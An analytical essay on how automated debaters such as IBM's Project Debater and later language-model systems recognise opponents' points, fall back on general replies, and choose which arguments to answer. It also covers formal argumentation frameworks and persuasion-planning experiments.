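Language models are much better at recognising points that a speaker states fairly directly. The closest modern counterpart to claim matching is key point matching, in which a model decides whether a short statement summarises part of an argument. *ArgCMV* (Gurjar, Goyal and Chandrasekharan, 2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o reached an F1 of 0.84 on a standard set of paired statements and arguments. Most of the arguments in that set are single sentences, which are far easier to follow than a speech.

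The researchers then used comments from a Reddit forum where people try to change each other's minds. These average almost 200 words and word fragments, about ten times the length of the arguments in the standard set. One model extracted the key points from each side of a discussion, and GPT-4o decided which of those points each comment expressed. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 100 comments. One put precision at 82 per cent and recall at 85 per cent, while the other put both at about 92 per cent.

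These results are much better than IBM's in 2019, but the task is different. The key points came from the discussion itself, whereas Project Debater has to predict its leads before the debate. The researchers also did not score implicit points separately, so a high average may mostly reflect points that the writers stated openly.

Extracting points directly from the opponent's words is still an advance, because it removes the need for a complete list of predictions and lets a system detect an argument that nobody prepared for. *Strategic Planning and Rationalizing on Trees Make LLMs Better Debaters* (2025) uses this ability in a debater that updates a record of claims and attacks after each speech. However, when Gurjar and colleagues had two checkers look for key points the model had missed, each found at least one in about 16 or 17 per cent of cases, mostly in long arguments with many points.

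*Conch* (2025) used OpenAI's o1 to identify the main points of disagreement in competitive debates and mark the passages that referred to them. Three people with at least five years' debating experience checked the results and found an average precision of 92.7 per cent. This suggests a model can follow a debate well enough to identify what it is about, although precision does not measure how many references the model missed.

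The results for implied meaning are more mixed. In one task in *ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026), a model sees an argument and two candidate assumptions, and picks the one that makes the conclusion follow. Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, scored 0.91 after seeing four examples. The compulsory voting speech requires a similar inference, but the task is easier because the model only has to choose between two given answers. An automated debater has to work out that something is missing and then find it among many possibilities.

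Arai and Ren (2026), in *DRInQ*, found a larger gap between models and people. They gave models an everyday question with a description of the situation, and asked which of five remarks the speaker was really making. On 400 difficult items, o3 got 67 per cent right, Claude Sonnet 4.5 65 per cent and GPT-5 62 per cent, compared with a human average of 88 per cent. The researchers chose these items partly because the intended answers and human judgements disagreed, so the models would probably do better on ordinary conversation. *Implicature in Interaction* (2025) notes that some leading models come close to human performance on selected tests of implied meaning, while smaller ones often take statements literally.

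In Arai and Ren's test, models often chose a meaning stronger than the situation supported. In one example, an older sibling sees a younger one struggling with heavy groceries and asks whether to carry some of them. People took this as a kind offer, but a model chose the meaning "You clearly can't handle that by yourself." A debater that makes the same error will attack a harsher claim than its opponent made, and the opponent can easily deny having made it.

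So language models are clearly better than the 2019 systems at finding points stated explicitly in a text, and probably better at finding implied ones. The size of the improvement on implied points is uncertain, because none of these tests uses IBM's speeches or measures how often a model recognises an implied claim in several minutes of spoken argument. The tests also cover only models from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

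### Doubt about what the opponent meant

A language model can also write out the reasoning that a speaker skipped. *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes* (2026) gave DeepSeek v3.2 a premise and a claim and asked for one, two or three intermediate steps between them. A debater could use these steps to look for the weak point in an argument, which Project Debater's prepared claims seldom allow. But the opponent may have had a different step in mind, even if the model's step is plausible. A model could connect "people have a right not to vote" to "compulsory voting is wrong" through democracy, personal freedom or the unfairness of fines. The system therefore needs to estimate how likely it is that it has chosen the opponent's step.

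Saparina and Lapata (2025) observe in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* that models often settle on one interpretation of an ambiguous request without telling the user. They trained models to list the possible interpretations, each with its own answer. The training rewarded models for covering the valid readings of ambiguous requests and for not inventing extra ones when a request was clear. The trained models covered more of the valid answers than the comparison methods. A debater could do something similar by saying, "If my opponent means that fines are unfair, we can abolish the fines. If the objection is to any duty to vote, then jury service is wrong too." This would take more speaking time, but it is safer than relying on one reading.

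Another method is to ask the model for its interpretation several times and see how much the answers vary. *SIL* (2025) does this in a system that follows spoken or written instructions. The system samples several readings of a command, measures how similar they are, and treats a wide spread as a sign of uncertainty. A debate system might sample ten readings of a speech and find the claim about democracy in seven of them. If it used 0.7 as its estimate of p, it would not rebut, because the estimate is just below the threshold of 0.75.

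That estimate would need the same calibration as any other score. Ten samples from one model may all repeat the same misunderstanding, because they are not independent. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) identifies a related problem with ambiguous questions. If a question could refer to more than one film, a model with information about only the 2016 version will find only one valid answer and miss the ambiguity. The paper reports that larger, more capable models tend to identify more of the valid answers.

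A weaker debater may therefore record less uncertainty than a stronger one about the same remark. If an opponent refers to a local dispute over parking fines that the model has never come across, all ten samples might interpret the remark as a general complaint about punishment. The system would then record near-certainty and rebut the wrong point. Its confidence that it can win the debate, which it estimates separately, could be just as high.

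## What Project Debater says when it has no matching reply

When no lead scores above the confidence threshold, Project Debater still has up to four minutes to fill in its second speech, and the audience expects it to answer the opponent. It can use a reply that requires less understanding of the opponent or present more of its own case.

### Four fallback responses

Suppose the opponent of closing the city centre adds that breaking the council's promise to the market traders would harm people who had planned around it. No lead covers the promise, so the system has to use a broader reply.

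The closest substitute is a general-purpose reply. If the system detects a wider claim in the speech, such as one about damage to the economy, it can use the prepared reply that the economy cannot be the only consideration. This addresses one of the concerns behind the promise but not the promise itself.

A cruder option, which Slonim and colleagues call a simple form of rebuttal, relies on single emotive words. In an invented example, a pattern for "harmful" might produce "My opponent calls closing the centre harmful, but traffic does harm every day." The system does not have to work out who would suffer or why, so it can easily make mistakes. It could give the same reply to an opponent who said "I don't claim the plan is harmful, only that it breaks a promise."

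The "even if" reply in Slonim's black market unit, which urges people to do what is right anyway, is even less specific. The system matches a claim before using the reply, but the reply is the same whichever claim it matched. A wrong match does little harm, because the reply neither denies the claim nor quite accepts it. But the reply assumes the point in dispute, because someone who defends the traders thinks that keeping the promise is the right thing to do.

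Project Debater can present more of its own case without understanding the opponent. The debate construction module takes arguments for the system's side, removes those that score too low or repeat each other, groups the rest by theme and fits them into a template. In the city centre debate, it might add a paragraph on asthma. The system can also look for arguments about related subjects, such as multi-party systems in a debate on the two-party system. This can go wrong, as in Slonim's example of a speech that offers global cooling as "a welcome alternative" to global warming.

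The second speech includes additional arguments even when the system has good replies. A listener therefore cannot tell whether the system included the paragraph on asthma because it lacked a reply or would have included it anyway.

These four responses are listed from most to least specific, but the system does not necessarily try them in that order. The debate construction module uses rules to choose among the proposed replies and the system's own arguments.

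### The debates of June 2018

In June 2018, IBM staged two debates in San Francisco, and Project Debater supported the motion in both. Noa Ovadia, an Israeli national champion, argued against subsidies for space exploration, and Dan Zafrir argued against greater use of telemedicine.

The Verge's *What it’s like to watch an IBM AI successfully debate humans* reports that Ovadia argued subsidies should either meet basic human needs or create something that only a government could, and that space exploration did neither. Project Debater replied, without addressing these criteria, that spending on space usually pays for itself through scientific discovery and that a country like the United States needs a space programme to be a great power.

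Project Debater could have turned its second argument into an answer with one more step. If only a government can run the kind of space programme that makes a country a great power, then space exploration meets one of Ovadia's criteria. To make this argument, the system would have had to recognise the criterion. But its leads are claims for or against the motion, and a general rule about what subsidies are for is not such a claim until someone applies it to space.

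The Verge's reporter could not tell whether the system had missed the test or avoided it. Human debaters sometimes ignore an opponent's criteria on purpose, because accepting them can mean losing the debate. Jeff Welser, who directed IBM's Almaden research lab, told the reporter that the system had missed the test.

Welser explained that the system scores how confident it is that it understood what the opponent said. If it is confident about a point, it tries to make a strong argument against that point. If it is less confident, it will "do its best to make an argument that'll be convincing as an argument", even if this does not exactly answer the point. He added that people sometimes do the same, and that IBM had made no effort to have the system play "tricky or dissembling games".

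His explanation broadly fits the published design, in which strict thresholds discard weak matches and other material replaces them. But "less confident" covers two situations. The system may have a lead for the opponent's point but give the match a low score, or it may have no lead and therefore no score. In Ovadia's test, the system probably had no lead. IBM could deal with low scores by improving the matcher, but no improvement to the matcher would let it find a claim that is missing from its list.

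The published design also supports Welser's denial, since Slonim and colleagues describe no component that recognises a strong objection and avoids it. But the audience hears the same speech whether or not IBM intended the system to avoid objections, and whether doing so is dishonest does not depend only on that intent. When Project Debater answers a claim, listeners can compare its restatement with what the opponent said. They have no restatement to check when the system moves on to its own case instead.

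In the telemedicine debate, Zafrir argued that the human touch is important in diagnosis. The Verge reports that Project Debater struggled with the point and fell back on a broader argument that its opponent might simply be afraid of innovation. It also called itself "a true believer in the power of technology".

This is weak even as a fallback. Someone can like new technology and still think a doctor needs to feel a patient's abdomen. Speculating about the opponent's fears gives no reason to believe a video diagnosis is reliable. Slonim's slides contain a more relevant reply for the same motion, the one about patients' prognosis. To choose it, the system would have to recognise that a point about touch is also about the quality of care.

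The slides also raise the possibility that the remark about fear was not a response to Zafrir. The sample opening speech on telemedicine, which the system would give before its opponent had spoken, contains both the "true believer" line and the appeal not to be afraid. Both are prepared text for the theme of technology. The Verge's reporter may have mistaken a prepared line for an answer, or the system may have returned to the theme in its second speech. Either way, the suggestion of fear probably came from a guess about what opponents of a technology usually say.

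Slonim gives a similar passage for a debate on the Paris climate agreement. The system predicts that its opponent will put immediate human interests first, and it demands evidence that ruining the environment would benefit anyone in the long run. This can be effective if the prediction is right, but the system commits to an answer before it has identified the opponent's argument.

Project Debater won the telemedicine debate anyway. Scientific American's *AI Can Now Debate with Humans and Sometimes Convince Them, Too* reports that nine people changed their position. According to Cutter Consortium, Ovadia won the debate on space, and the audience found both humans more effective speakers but thought the system had the stronger argument on telemedicine. The telemedicine result shows that a debater can miss an important point and still win, but it is poor evidence that the fallback persuaded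 anyone, because few votes changed and the audience was friendly, with a significant number of IBM researchers in it.

### Natarajan's concession

Harish Natarajan had not seen Project Debater in action before their debate on preschool subsidies in February 2019, but he knew that it could draw on 400 million documents. The New Yorker's *The Limits of Political Debate* (2021) reports that he therefore decided not to dispute its facts. He expected the system to prepare for an opponent who said "no", so he planned to say "yes, but", conceding that its information was accurate and challenging the conclusion.

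Project Debater opened with studies that found that investment in preschools improves health and the economy and reduces crime and dependence on welfare. Natarajan answered that many things are good for society, including health care. According to CNN (2019), he also argued in his opening speech that subsidies would use up resources that middle-class families could spend on other things, and that some families would still be unable to afford a place. He thus accepted that preschool does good but disputed that this was reason enough for the state to subsidise it.

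Replies from the news were poorly suited to answering this approach, because they consist of evidence against a particular claim. If an opponent says that preschool has no lasting benefits, the system can cite a study that found them. But suppose a billion dollars spent on preschools produces two billion in benefits, and the same amount spent on health care produces three billion. A study that correctly measures the benefits of preschool would not rebut Natarajan's argument. The system would need to compare preschool with the alternatives, and Natarajan could choose which alternatives to mention.

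General replies could also fit the opponent's argument badly. MPR News' *AI debates a human* (2019) quotes a line from Project Debater about its opponents: "Would they prefer poor people on their doorsteps, begging for money?" A debater could say this about almost anyone who opposes welfare spending. It might embarrass an opponent who seemed indifferent to poverty, but Natarajan argued that other spending might do more good.

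Some of Natarajan's objections were still predictable. Arthur Applbaum, a political philosopher at Harvard, told The New Yorker that Natarajan had used standard objections: the policy would not work in practice, would be wasteful and would have unintended consequences. IBM built the argument knowledge base for objections of this kind, so the system was more likely to find a general reply than a specific one.

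Project Debater's opening speech also contained material for a strong answer. If preschools eventually pay for themselves, subsidising them need not leave less money for health care in the long run. On rewatching the debate, The New Yorker's writer noticed that Natarajan never really rebutted the claim that the subsidies would pay for themselves. Natarajan could reasonably concede the benefits and argue that other spending mattered more, but his objection about resources was much weaker if the money came back. To point this out, Project Debater would have had to connect an argument it had already made to an objection it had just heard, and a prepared pair of claim and reply does not provide that connection.

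CNN's reporter thought Project Debater's rebuttal was more like a continuation of its initial argument than an answer to Natarajan, and that its best counter-arguments came in the closing statement. Futurism's matching account comes from CNN, so it doesn't independently confirm this, and the system may have answered more than the reporter noticed. In his own rebuttal, Natarajan objected that it was unrealistic to expect a government to have an unrestricted budget, so Project Debater had presumably already argued that the state could afford the subsidies. That argument would bear directly on his point about resources.

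Under the strict American convention, counter-arguments saved for the closing statement could come too late to count. But some of these may have been on time, because Natarajan may not have raised the points they answered until his second speech.

Before the debate, 79 per cent of the audience supported subsidies and 13 per cent opposed them. Afterwards, 62 per cent supported them and 30 per cent opposed them, so Natarajan gained 17 percentage points and won. Slonim and colleagues point out that the starting vote made the system's task harder, because it could win over at most 21 per cent of the audience, while Natarajan could win over up to 87 per cent.

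The vote does not show how much of the result was due to a missing rebuttal rather than to delivery or Natarajan's skill. Fortune (2019) adds that the debate took place at IBM's Think conference, before hundreds of journalists, technology industry insiders and software engineers, who may not have reacted as the general public would.

Synced (2019) reports that almost 60 per cent of the audience said Project Debater had taught them more about the subject, compared with 20 per cent for Natarajan. The journalist Ronald Bailey, who drew on the video and transcript, similarly contrasts the system's research data with Natarajan's arguments, which were largely from principle. A speech that keeps adding evidence can inform people without answering the opponent, so the poll is compatible with the vote.

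The system was also debating a favourable topic. The motion was not in its training data, but according to Slonim's slides, IBM selected it from a test set after assessing the chances of a meaningful debate. The audience was therefore unlikely to see what Project Debater does when it has very little to say.

### Results across many motions

Slonim and colleagues tested a wider range of debates by having people read speeches on 78 motions. Each reader saw an opening speech by Project Debater, an opposing speech recorded by a human expert, and a second Project Debater speech meant to reply and add arguments. The readers did not know who or what had produced the speeches. Twenty people per motion rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, whether the first speaker had given a decent performance. The average rating was at least 4 on 50 motions and above the neutral 3 on 75 of the 78.

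The researchers included a control to check that these ratings were meaningful. They kept the opening speeches but replaced Project Debater's later speech with one it had generated for a different motion, so a reader might see two speeches about telemedicine followed by one about gambling. This version received significantly lower ratings.

The control shows that readers noticed when the system abandoned the subject, but not whether they would notice a speech that stayed on the subject without answering the opponent's points, which is what a shift of argument usually involves. The researchers could have tested this by keeping the motion and replacing only the replies with more arguments for the system's own side.

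The setup was also easier than a real debate in one respect, because no one replied to Project Debater's later speech and so no opponent could point out an argument it had left unanswered. The researchers compared the system with human experts only on opening speeches, which do not require a rebuttal.

The researchers also measured how much each type of content contributed to Project Debater's speeches on the 78 motions. Because of rounding, the shares do not add up to exactly 100 per cent.

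| Content | Share of words |
|---|---|
| Arguments mined from news articles | 41.8% |
| Arguments from the knowledge base | 27.0% |
| Conventional canned text | 17.6% |
| Replies to the opponent | 11.3% |
| Restatements of the opponent's claims | 2.4% |

The system's own arguments take up about five times as many words as its replies and restatements combined. But a fair comparison with human debaters should leave out the opening speech. If all three speeches ran to their maximum length, the last two would take up six of the ten minutes, and replies and restatements would fill about 23 per cent of those six minutes. St Leonard's College suggests that second speakers spend 25 to 35 per cent of their time on rebuttal, so on this rough estimate Project Debater spent only slightly less than a human might.

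These shares do not measure the quality of the replies, because a study that directly contradicts the opponent and a vague "even if" both count as replies. They also do not separate arguments the system would have used anyway from those it used because it had no reply. They therefore cannot show how often the system used a fallback, which one it chose in a particular debate, or whether another would have worked better.

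Speech length is a clearer sign that the system sometimes ran out of material. In a separate set of 36 motions, it averaged 1,496 words on its strongest motions and 793 on its weakest. At 150 words a minute, the longer speeches would fill almost exactly the ten minutes allowed to each side, and the shorter ones would last just over five.

Mined arguments accounted for the largest difference in length between the strongest and weakest motions. The system draws these arguments from the same newspapers as many of its leads and specific replies. If the newspapers rarely discuss a subject, the system is likely to lack both a direct reply and enough arguments of its own to use instead. It can still use the knowledge base and canned text, but it also produced fewer words from these on the weakest motions.

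Having more to say would not always have solved the problem. On a motion against subsidising athletes, the system presented several arguments about athletes' health problems but only partly addressed whether subsidies were a good policy. If an opponent had argued that poorer athletes could not afford to train without public money, the health arguments would have done little to answer the point.

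## Formal rules and plans for choosing between a reply and a new argument

Rule-based dialogue systems store each argument along with the arguments it attacks. A program can use this record to work out whether a new argument would help a debater as much as a direct reply would. Project Debater does not list its opponent's arguments, so it cannot calculate which unanswered objection would most weaken its case.

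### Which arguments survive

Many of these systems build on a framework that the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung published in 1995. It consists of a set of arguments and a record of which ones attack which. Once the attacks are recorded, the framework no longer uses the content of the arguments.

In the debate on closing the city centre, P is the argument that the council should close the centre because children will breathe fewer exhaust fumes. Q is the argument that the council should leave the streets open because many customers drive and the shops will lose them. P and Q have opposite conclusions, so each attacks the other. R is the argument that customers drive because they can park at the door, so their driving does not mean they would stay away if they had to walk. R undercuts Q, and nothing attacks R.

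Dung proposed conditions for a set of arguments that someone could reasonably accept together. *Strategic Argumentation Dialogues for Persuasion* (Hadoux, Hunter and Polberg, 2021) summarises two conditions. No argument in the set attacks another, and whenever an outside argument attacks a member, some member attacks the outside argument. P and R together meet both conditions.

Grounded semantics, the most cautious version of the theory, accepts every argument that has no attackers left, rejects every argument that an accepted one attacks, and repeats these steps until nothing changes. Here it accepts R first and therefore rejects Q. P then has no attackers left, so it is accepted too. Without R, P and Q would block each other and neither would be accepted.

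The basic framework has no obvious place for a debater who grants that shops will lose customers but argues that children's health matters more. Hadoux and colleagues describe an extension for such cases, the value-based framework, which gives each argument a value, such as health or trade, and each audience a ranking of the values. An attack fails if the audience ranks the attacked argument's value above the attacking argument's value. For listeners who put health above trade, Q cannot defeat P, even if the shops do lose customers.

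### When a new argument counts as relevant

A framework of this kind describes the state of an argument at one moment. Prakken's *Coherence and Flexibility in Dialogue Games for Argumentation* (2005) turned it into rules for a conversation between two players. After the opening, every move must reply to one earlier move by the other player, either attacking it or surrendering to it.

| Move | Attacking replies | Surrendering replies |
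|---|---|---|
| Make a claim | Ask why | Concede the claim |
| Ask why | Give an argument for the claim | Retract the claim |
| Give an argument | Ask why a premise is true, or give an argument that defeats it | Concede a premise or the conclusion |

A reply need not target the latest move. In Prakken's example, Paul claims that his car is safe because it has an airbag. Olga concedes the airbag but objects that newspapers have reported airbags expanding without cause. Paul answers that newspapers are unreliable on technical matters. Olga then returns to Paul's original argument without defending the newspapers, and objects this time that the car's maximum speed is very high.

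Olga has left Paul's point about newspapers unanswered, which the rules allow. She can still reply later, and she may never need to if Paul cannot answer the point about the car's speed. Under the strict American convention, she would have lost the chance to reply.

To decide which moves a player may make, Prakken gives a status to each attacking move, including the opening claim or argument. A move is "in" if all the attacks on it are out, or if the other player has surrendered to it. Otherwise it is "out". The player who made the opening move is currently winning if that move is in. There is therefore a winner at any point, so a player can't avoid losing by never conceding anything.

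An attack is relevant only if it changes the status of the opening move. A surrender is relevant if an attack on the same target would have been relevant.

The four moves below illustrate the rule. A opens with P, the argument about exhaust fumes. B attacks P with Q, about the shops, and A defeats Q with R, about parking at the door. B has no answer to R and attacks P with a new argument, S, that the streets should stay open because closing them would send lorries past a primary school.

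| Move | Target | Status of P afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A argues P | None | In |
| B argues Q | P | Out |
| A argues R | Q | In |
| B argues S | P | Out |

S is a shift of argument, since B owed an answer to R. It is also relevant, because P was in before B spoke and is out afterwards. A now has to answer the point about lorries, regardless of what happened to the point about parking.

B could have openly conceded R before raising S. That concession also passes the test, because a successful attack on R would have revived Q and put P out. But a player cannot revoke a surrender, so conceding R would prevent B from returning to it later with a better answer. The rules therefore give B a reason to say nothing about R, and they do not account for the credibility that an open concession may protect.

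Now suppose A has given two defeaters of Q. One is R, and the other is that most shoppers come by bus. B replies to the second that the bus figures come from weekdays and most people shop on Saturdays. This may be an excellent direct rebuttal, but it is irrelevant by Prakken's test because R still defeats Q, so Q stays out and P stays in.

B would need two successful replies to revive Q, but only one new argument to put P out. If B has time for only one point, the argument about lorries is the better choice, even though it leaves both of A's arguments unanswered.

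This position cannot arise under Prakken's strictest rules. Once A has given R, P is already in, so a second defeater would itself be irrelevant and the turn passes to B. The position arises easily when each side makes several points in one speech. Prakken offers a weaker test for such cases, and mentions parliamentary debate as one. A move meets this test if it creates a new way for the speaker to win or removes one of the other player's ways to win. B's reply about Saturdays meets it by removing one of A's two defences of P. The weaker test would also suit Project Debater's debates better, but even under that test B is still losing until R is answered.

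Suppose A instead answers Q, the argument about shops, with a new argument that closing the streets would let ambulances through faster. The two arguments conflict because Q supports leaving the streets open. Whether A's argument defeats Q depends on how strong each one is, which Prakken leaves to the underlying logic. A has given a counterargument if the logic ranks it above Q, but hasn't answered Q if the new argument ranks lower.

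The relevance test also depends only on where a move attaches and what it changes, not on its content. Prakken points out that "You owe me 50,000 dollars since the earth is round" could therefore pass. A player who has run out of arguments can also keep asking why each new premise is true, and each question puts the burden back on the other side until they answer it.

Prakken proves that the winner under his rules is the player whom grounded semantics would favour, once any premises left undefended are excluded. The proof covers finite dialogues without surrenders in which the players have made every counterargument that the material already in the dialogue allows. Real debaters miss some of these counterarguments. If B never thinks of the lorries, P stays in, even if they would be a serious problem.

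### Planning for a particular listener

These rules establish that S is allowed, but not whether anyone will find it convincing. People do not follow Dung's theory closely when they argue. In *Providing Arguments in Discussions Based on the Prediction of Human Argumentative Behavior*, Rosenfeld and Kraus analysed more than 130 human discussions and 140 questionnaires and found that argumentation theory was a poor predictor of the arguments people chose. Their model predicted the choices with 76 per cent accuracy.

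The persuasion agent SPA combines a formal model of the arguments with machine learning and a method for planning a series of moves when the other person's responses are uncertain. In two field experiments with more than 100 people, SPA persuaded participants significantly more often than a baseline agent did, and it was no worse at persuading them than other people were.

Hadoux and colleagues built a system that uses a model of its listener to plan its arguments, and tested it on the topic of UK tuition fees, which were then £9,000 a year at most universities. The system asks for the person's opinion and argues the opposite. The researchers wrote 146 arguments by hand, using material from forums and newspapers, and linked them into two graphs showing which arguments attack which, one for each side.

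The system shows users the stored objections to what it has just said, and they reply only by ticking the ones they hold or ticking that none applies. The system must answer every objection in the user's first reply. After that it can leave some out, because answering them all may tire the listener. In one sample dialogue, the user raised 15 objections and the system left five unanswered.

In each later turn, the system has to attack something the user has just said, so it cannot introduce a wholly unconnected argument. It chooses which objections to answer and which arguments to use against them.

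The model of the listener consists of beliefs and concerns. Beliefs are estimates, from 0 to 1, of how far the person accepts each argument. Concerns are the things the person cares about, such as student finances or fairness. Hadoux and colleagues illustrate the difference with a hospital fundraiser who stops someone who is probably a professor. The professor may be equally convinced that the hospital funds cancer research and that it funds hearing equipment, but is likely to care more about the research.

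To build the model, the researchers asked 80 people to rate how much they believed each argument. Another 110 people ranked the concerns and took a short personality test, so that the system could predict a new user's ranking from a few questions.

For each possible reply a, the system estimates an expected value. With d standing for a complete dialogue that could follow the reply, the rule is:

**V(a) = Σ Pr(d | a) × C(d) × B(d)**

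Pr(d | a) is the probability that dialogue d follows reply a. C(d) is a score from 0 to 1 for how well the system's arguments match the user's concerns, compared with the arguments it could have used instead. B(d) is the user's predicted belief in the system's view at the end of the dialogue. The system picks the reply with the highest total.

Suppose a user objects to fees because of debt and poor teaching, and the system will answer only one of these concerns. The numbers here are invented. The reply about debt has a concern score of 0.8. It has a 60 per cent chance of leading to a final belief of 0.7 and a 40 per cent chance of leading to 0.4, which averages 0.58. Its value is therefore 0.8 × 0.58, or about 0.46. The reply about teaching has a higher average final belief, 0.78, but a concern score of only 0.5, so its value is 0.39.

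The system therefore answers the point about debt, even though it predicts that the other reply would convince the user more. Because it multiplies the two scores, a low score on either measure lowers the total. Multiplying them is hard to justify if the only aim is to change belief, unless people are more open to arguments about their own concerns than the belief estimates reflect.

There are too many possible dialogues to evaluate them all, so the system samples them with Monte Carlo tree search, which game-playing programs such as AlphaGo also use. It simulates what the user might believe and which objections the user might raise or withhold, plays the conversation to the end, and scores it. It repeats this 1,000 times before each turn. Users waited half a second to five seconds for a reply.

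Hadoux and colleagues also assume that a successful reply only partly repairs the damage from an objection. In one of their examples, a user believes an argument at 0.8. An objection the user believes at 0.6 lowers this to 0.32, and a reply believed at 0.7 raises it to 0.71. In Dung's framework, defeating the objection restores the original argument completely. If belief works as Hadoux and colleagues assume, a debater who answers every objection well can still finish with a less convincing case than at the start.

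The researchers compared the planning system with one that used the same graphs and rules but chose its replies at random. Participants rated their opinion from −3 to 3 before and after the dialogue, and the table shows their average movement towards the system's view. A dialogue counts as complete if the system answered every objection and the user never reported disagreeing for a reason not on the list.

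| Dialogues | Planned replies | Random replies |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.162 (126 people) | 0.139 (119 people) |
| Complete | 0.165 (104 people) | 0.203 (77 people) |
| Incomplete | 0.152 (22 people) | 0.022 (42 people) |

The change was statistically significant for the planning system but not for the random one. This is weak evidence that planning helped, because the two systems' averages differ by only 0.023 on a six-point scale. About 52 per cent of the planning system's users moved towards its view and 41 per cent moved away, compared with 49 and 37 per cent for the random system.

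The complete dialogues test Dung's theory better than they test planning. In all of them, the system had an unanswered reply to every objection, so it won by the formal rules. Hadoux and colleagues point out that most of these wins changed people's opinions very little.

When replies were chosen at random, people in complete dialogues moved much further than people in incomplete ones. The difference almost disappeared when the system planned its replies. The experiment cannot show whether well-chosen omissions are harmless, though, because the planning system was free to skip points but almost never did. Of its 126 dialogues, 22 were incomplete, and only three of those left a listed objection unanswered. In the other 19, the user had an objection that the menu did not contain.

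### A chatbot that often has no match

Chalaguine and Hunter (2020), in *A Persuasive Chatbot using a Crowd-Sourced Argument Graph and Concerns*, let people type their own arguments. Their chatbot defends the same university fees, using a graph built from 1,288 arguments that members of the public supplied. An earlier chatbot of theirs, which argued for eating less meat, had shown promising results by appealing to people's concerns without understanding their arguments.

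When a user types an argument, the new chatbot looks for the closest one in the graph by cosine similarity, the measure IBM's researchers used in claim matching. If it finds a match, it replies with one of the stored counterarguments. If not, it uses one of seven default arguments for keeping the fees, which members of the public had also written and voted for.

A default argument is a fallback response, which the user sees as a shift of argument. Default arguments were the chatbot's most common kind of reply. An average chat had 24 turns, 12 of them the chatbot's, and seven of those 12 were default arguments. The chatbot had seven default arguments in total, so a typical user may have heard all of them if it did not repeat any.

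Chalaguine and Hunter tested two versions of their system. The baseline version chose at random among the counterarguments to the matched argument. The strategic version classified the user's argument under one of five concerns, such as student finance, employment or fairness, and then chose a counterargument that addressed the same concern. If a user complained about debt, for example, the strategic version would choose a counterargument about loans over one about jobs.

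If none of the stored counterarguments addressed the user's concern, the strategic version used a default argument. It could therefore skip an available direct reply because that reply was about something the user had not raised.

Fifty people talked to each version and gave their opinion before and after on a five-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement.

| Result | Baseline | Strategic |
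|---|---|---|
| Moved towards the chatbot's view | 4 | 23 |
| Did not change | 41 | 26 |
| Moved away from it | 5 | 1 |
| Found its arguments relevant | 21 | 31 |
| Felt understood | 16 | 15 |
| Felt it had addressed all their points | 13 | 10 |

The strategic version changed far more opinions. More of its users found its arguments relevant, but they were no more likely to feel understood, and only ten thought it had addressed all their points. Evidently, people can change their minds about fees even when they notice that some of their objections went unanswered.

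It is less certain how much of the gain came from the concerns. The strategic version chose different counterarguments from the baseline and also had an extra reason to use defaults. The researchers trained its concern classifier partly on the baseline chats, so those chats must have come first, and the two groups of users may have differed in other ways. Users also reported their own opinions, right after the conversation.

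The result is much larger than the one Hadoux and colleagues found on the same topic, but the two scales are hard to compare because a slider with steps of 0.01 picks up small changes that a five-point scale misses. Of the users who got random replies from Hadoux and colleagues' system, 14 per cent reported no change, compared with 82 per cent of those who talked to the baseline chatbot.

### What the calculations take for granted

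All these methods assume that someone has already identified the arguments and the attacks between them. Prakken's players state their moves in a formal language and name the target of each one. Hadoux and colleagues gave people a menu so that the system would not have to interpret what they wrote.

The menu had more than a hundred carefully written arguments behind it, but in about 15 per cent of the planned dialogues and 18 per cent of the random ones, the user disagreed with something the system had said and found no listed objection that applied. The planner could not weigh these users' own objections because they were not in the graph.

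If users type free text instead of choosing from a menu, the program has to work out where their text belongs in the graph. Even if a language model builds the graph during the debate, the graph has to be right, because one misplaced argument can reverse the result of the calculation.

Suppose B answers R, the point about parking at the door, with the story of an aunt whose bakery lost its regular customers when the council moved the parking spaces five minutes away. The story is evidence that people do stay away if they have to walk. But a program might classify it as another complaint about shops losing customers, and so as a repeat of Q. It would then still record R as unanswered, Q as out and P as safe, and advise A to say nothing more about the shops, even though the audience has just heard B answer R.

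## How language-model debaters choose which points to answer

A language model can write a fluent reply to any argument, including one it has misinterpreted. Suppose a debater who opposes closing the city centre cites the council's promise to the market traders. A model that has no information about the promise could still answer, "A council's first duty is to the whole city, and traders will gain from streets where people want to linger." This reply does not address whether the council may break its promise, even though it sounds like a rebuttal.

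Project Debater used its fallback responses when no match passed its threshold. A language model has no such threshold unless a designer adds one, so when it lacks a good rebuttal, it tends to give a weak or irrelevant one. Because the model can say something about every point, a person or a program has to choose which points to spend time on.

Even in simple setups, debaters have little room to answer every point. Lai (2026), in *Do LLM Debates Repeat Arguments Differently Across Languages?*, staged debates between four recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and required exactly five sentences in most turns. A program that split each turn into at most four arguments found almost four on average. A speaker who answered them all would have about one sentence for each and one left for its own case. Lai's basic prompt told the models to defend their side and respond to the previous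 speaker, but let them choose which points to answer. Other designers control the choice through more specific instructions, planning or training.

### Answering every point

DeepDebater, the system in *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system*, mostly avoids choosing among its opponent's points by answering all of them. It competes in American policy debate, an eight-speech format in which one team proposes a specific plan and the other argues against it. The teams rely heavily on "cards", quotations from published sources, each with a citation and a short statement of what it is supposed to show.

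The system has the most freedom in its first speech against a plan. One group of agents chooses a set of attacks. Some dispute the cards in the opponent's speech, while others introduce new arguments, such as a harm the plan would cause (a "disadvantage") or a better alternative (a "counterplan"). Against a plan to close the city centre, the system might argue that the opponent's study of exhaust fumes measured motorways rather than shopping streets, and that diverted lorries would pass a primary school. Separate groups of agents then develop each attack. They search more than three million cards by keyword, draft the argument and pass it to a reviewer, which can send it back for another round.

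Agents have less choice in later speeches, because a rebuttal must respond to every argument in the speech before it. They receive the full transcript so far. The requirement suits a format where judges treat dropped arguments as true, but it doesn't determine how much time each reply should get or ensure that the reply is good. Every substantive claim must also be supported by a card, which makes invented evidence less likely, though a genuine quotation can still fail to address the opponent's argument.

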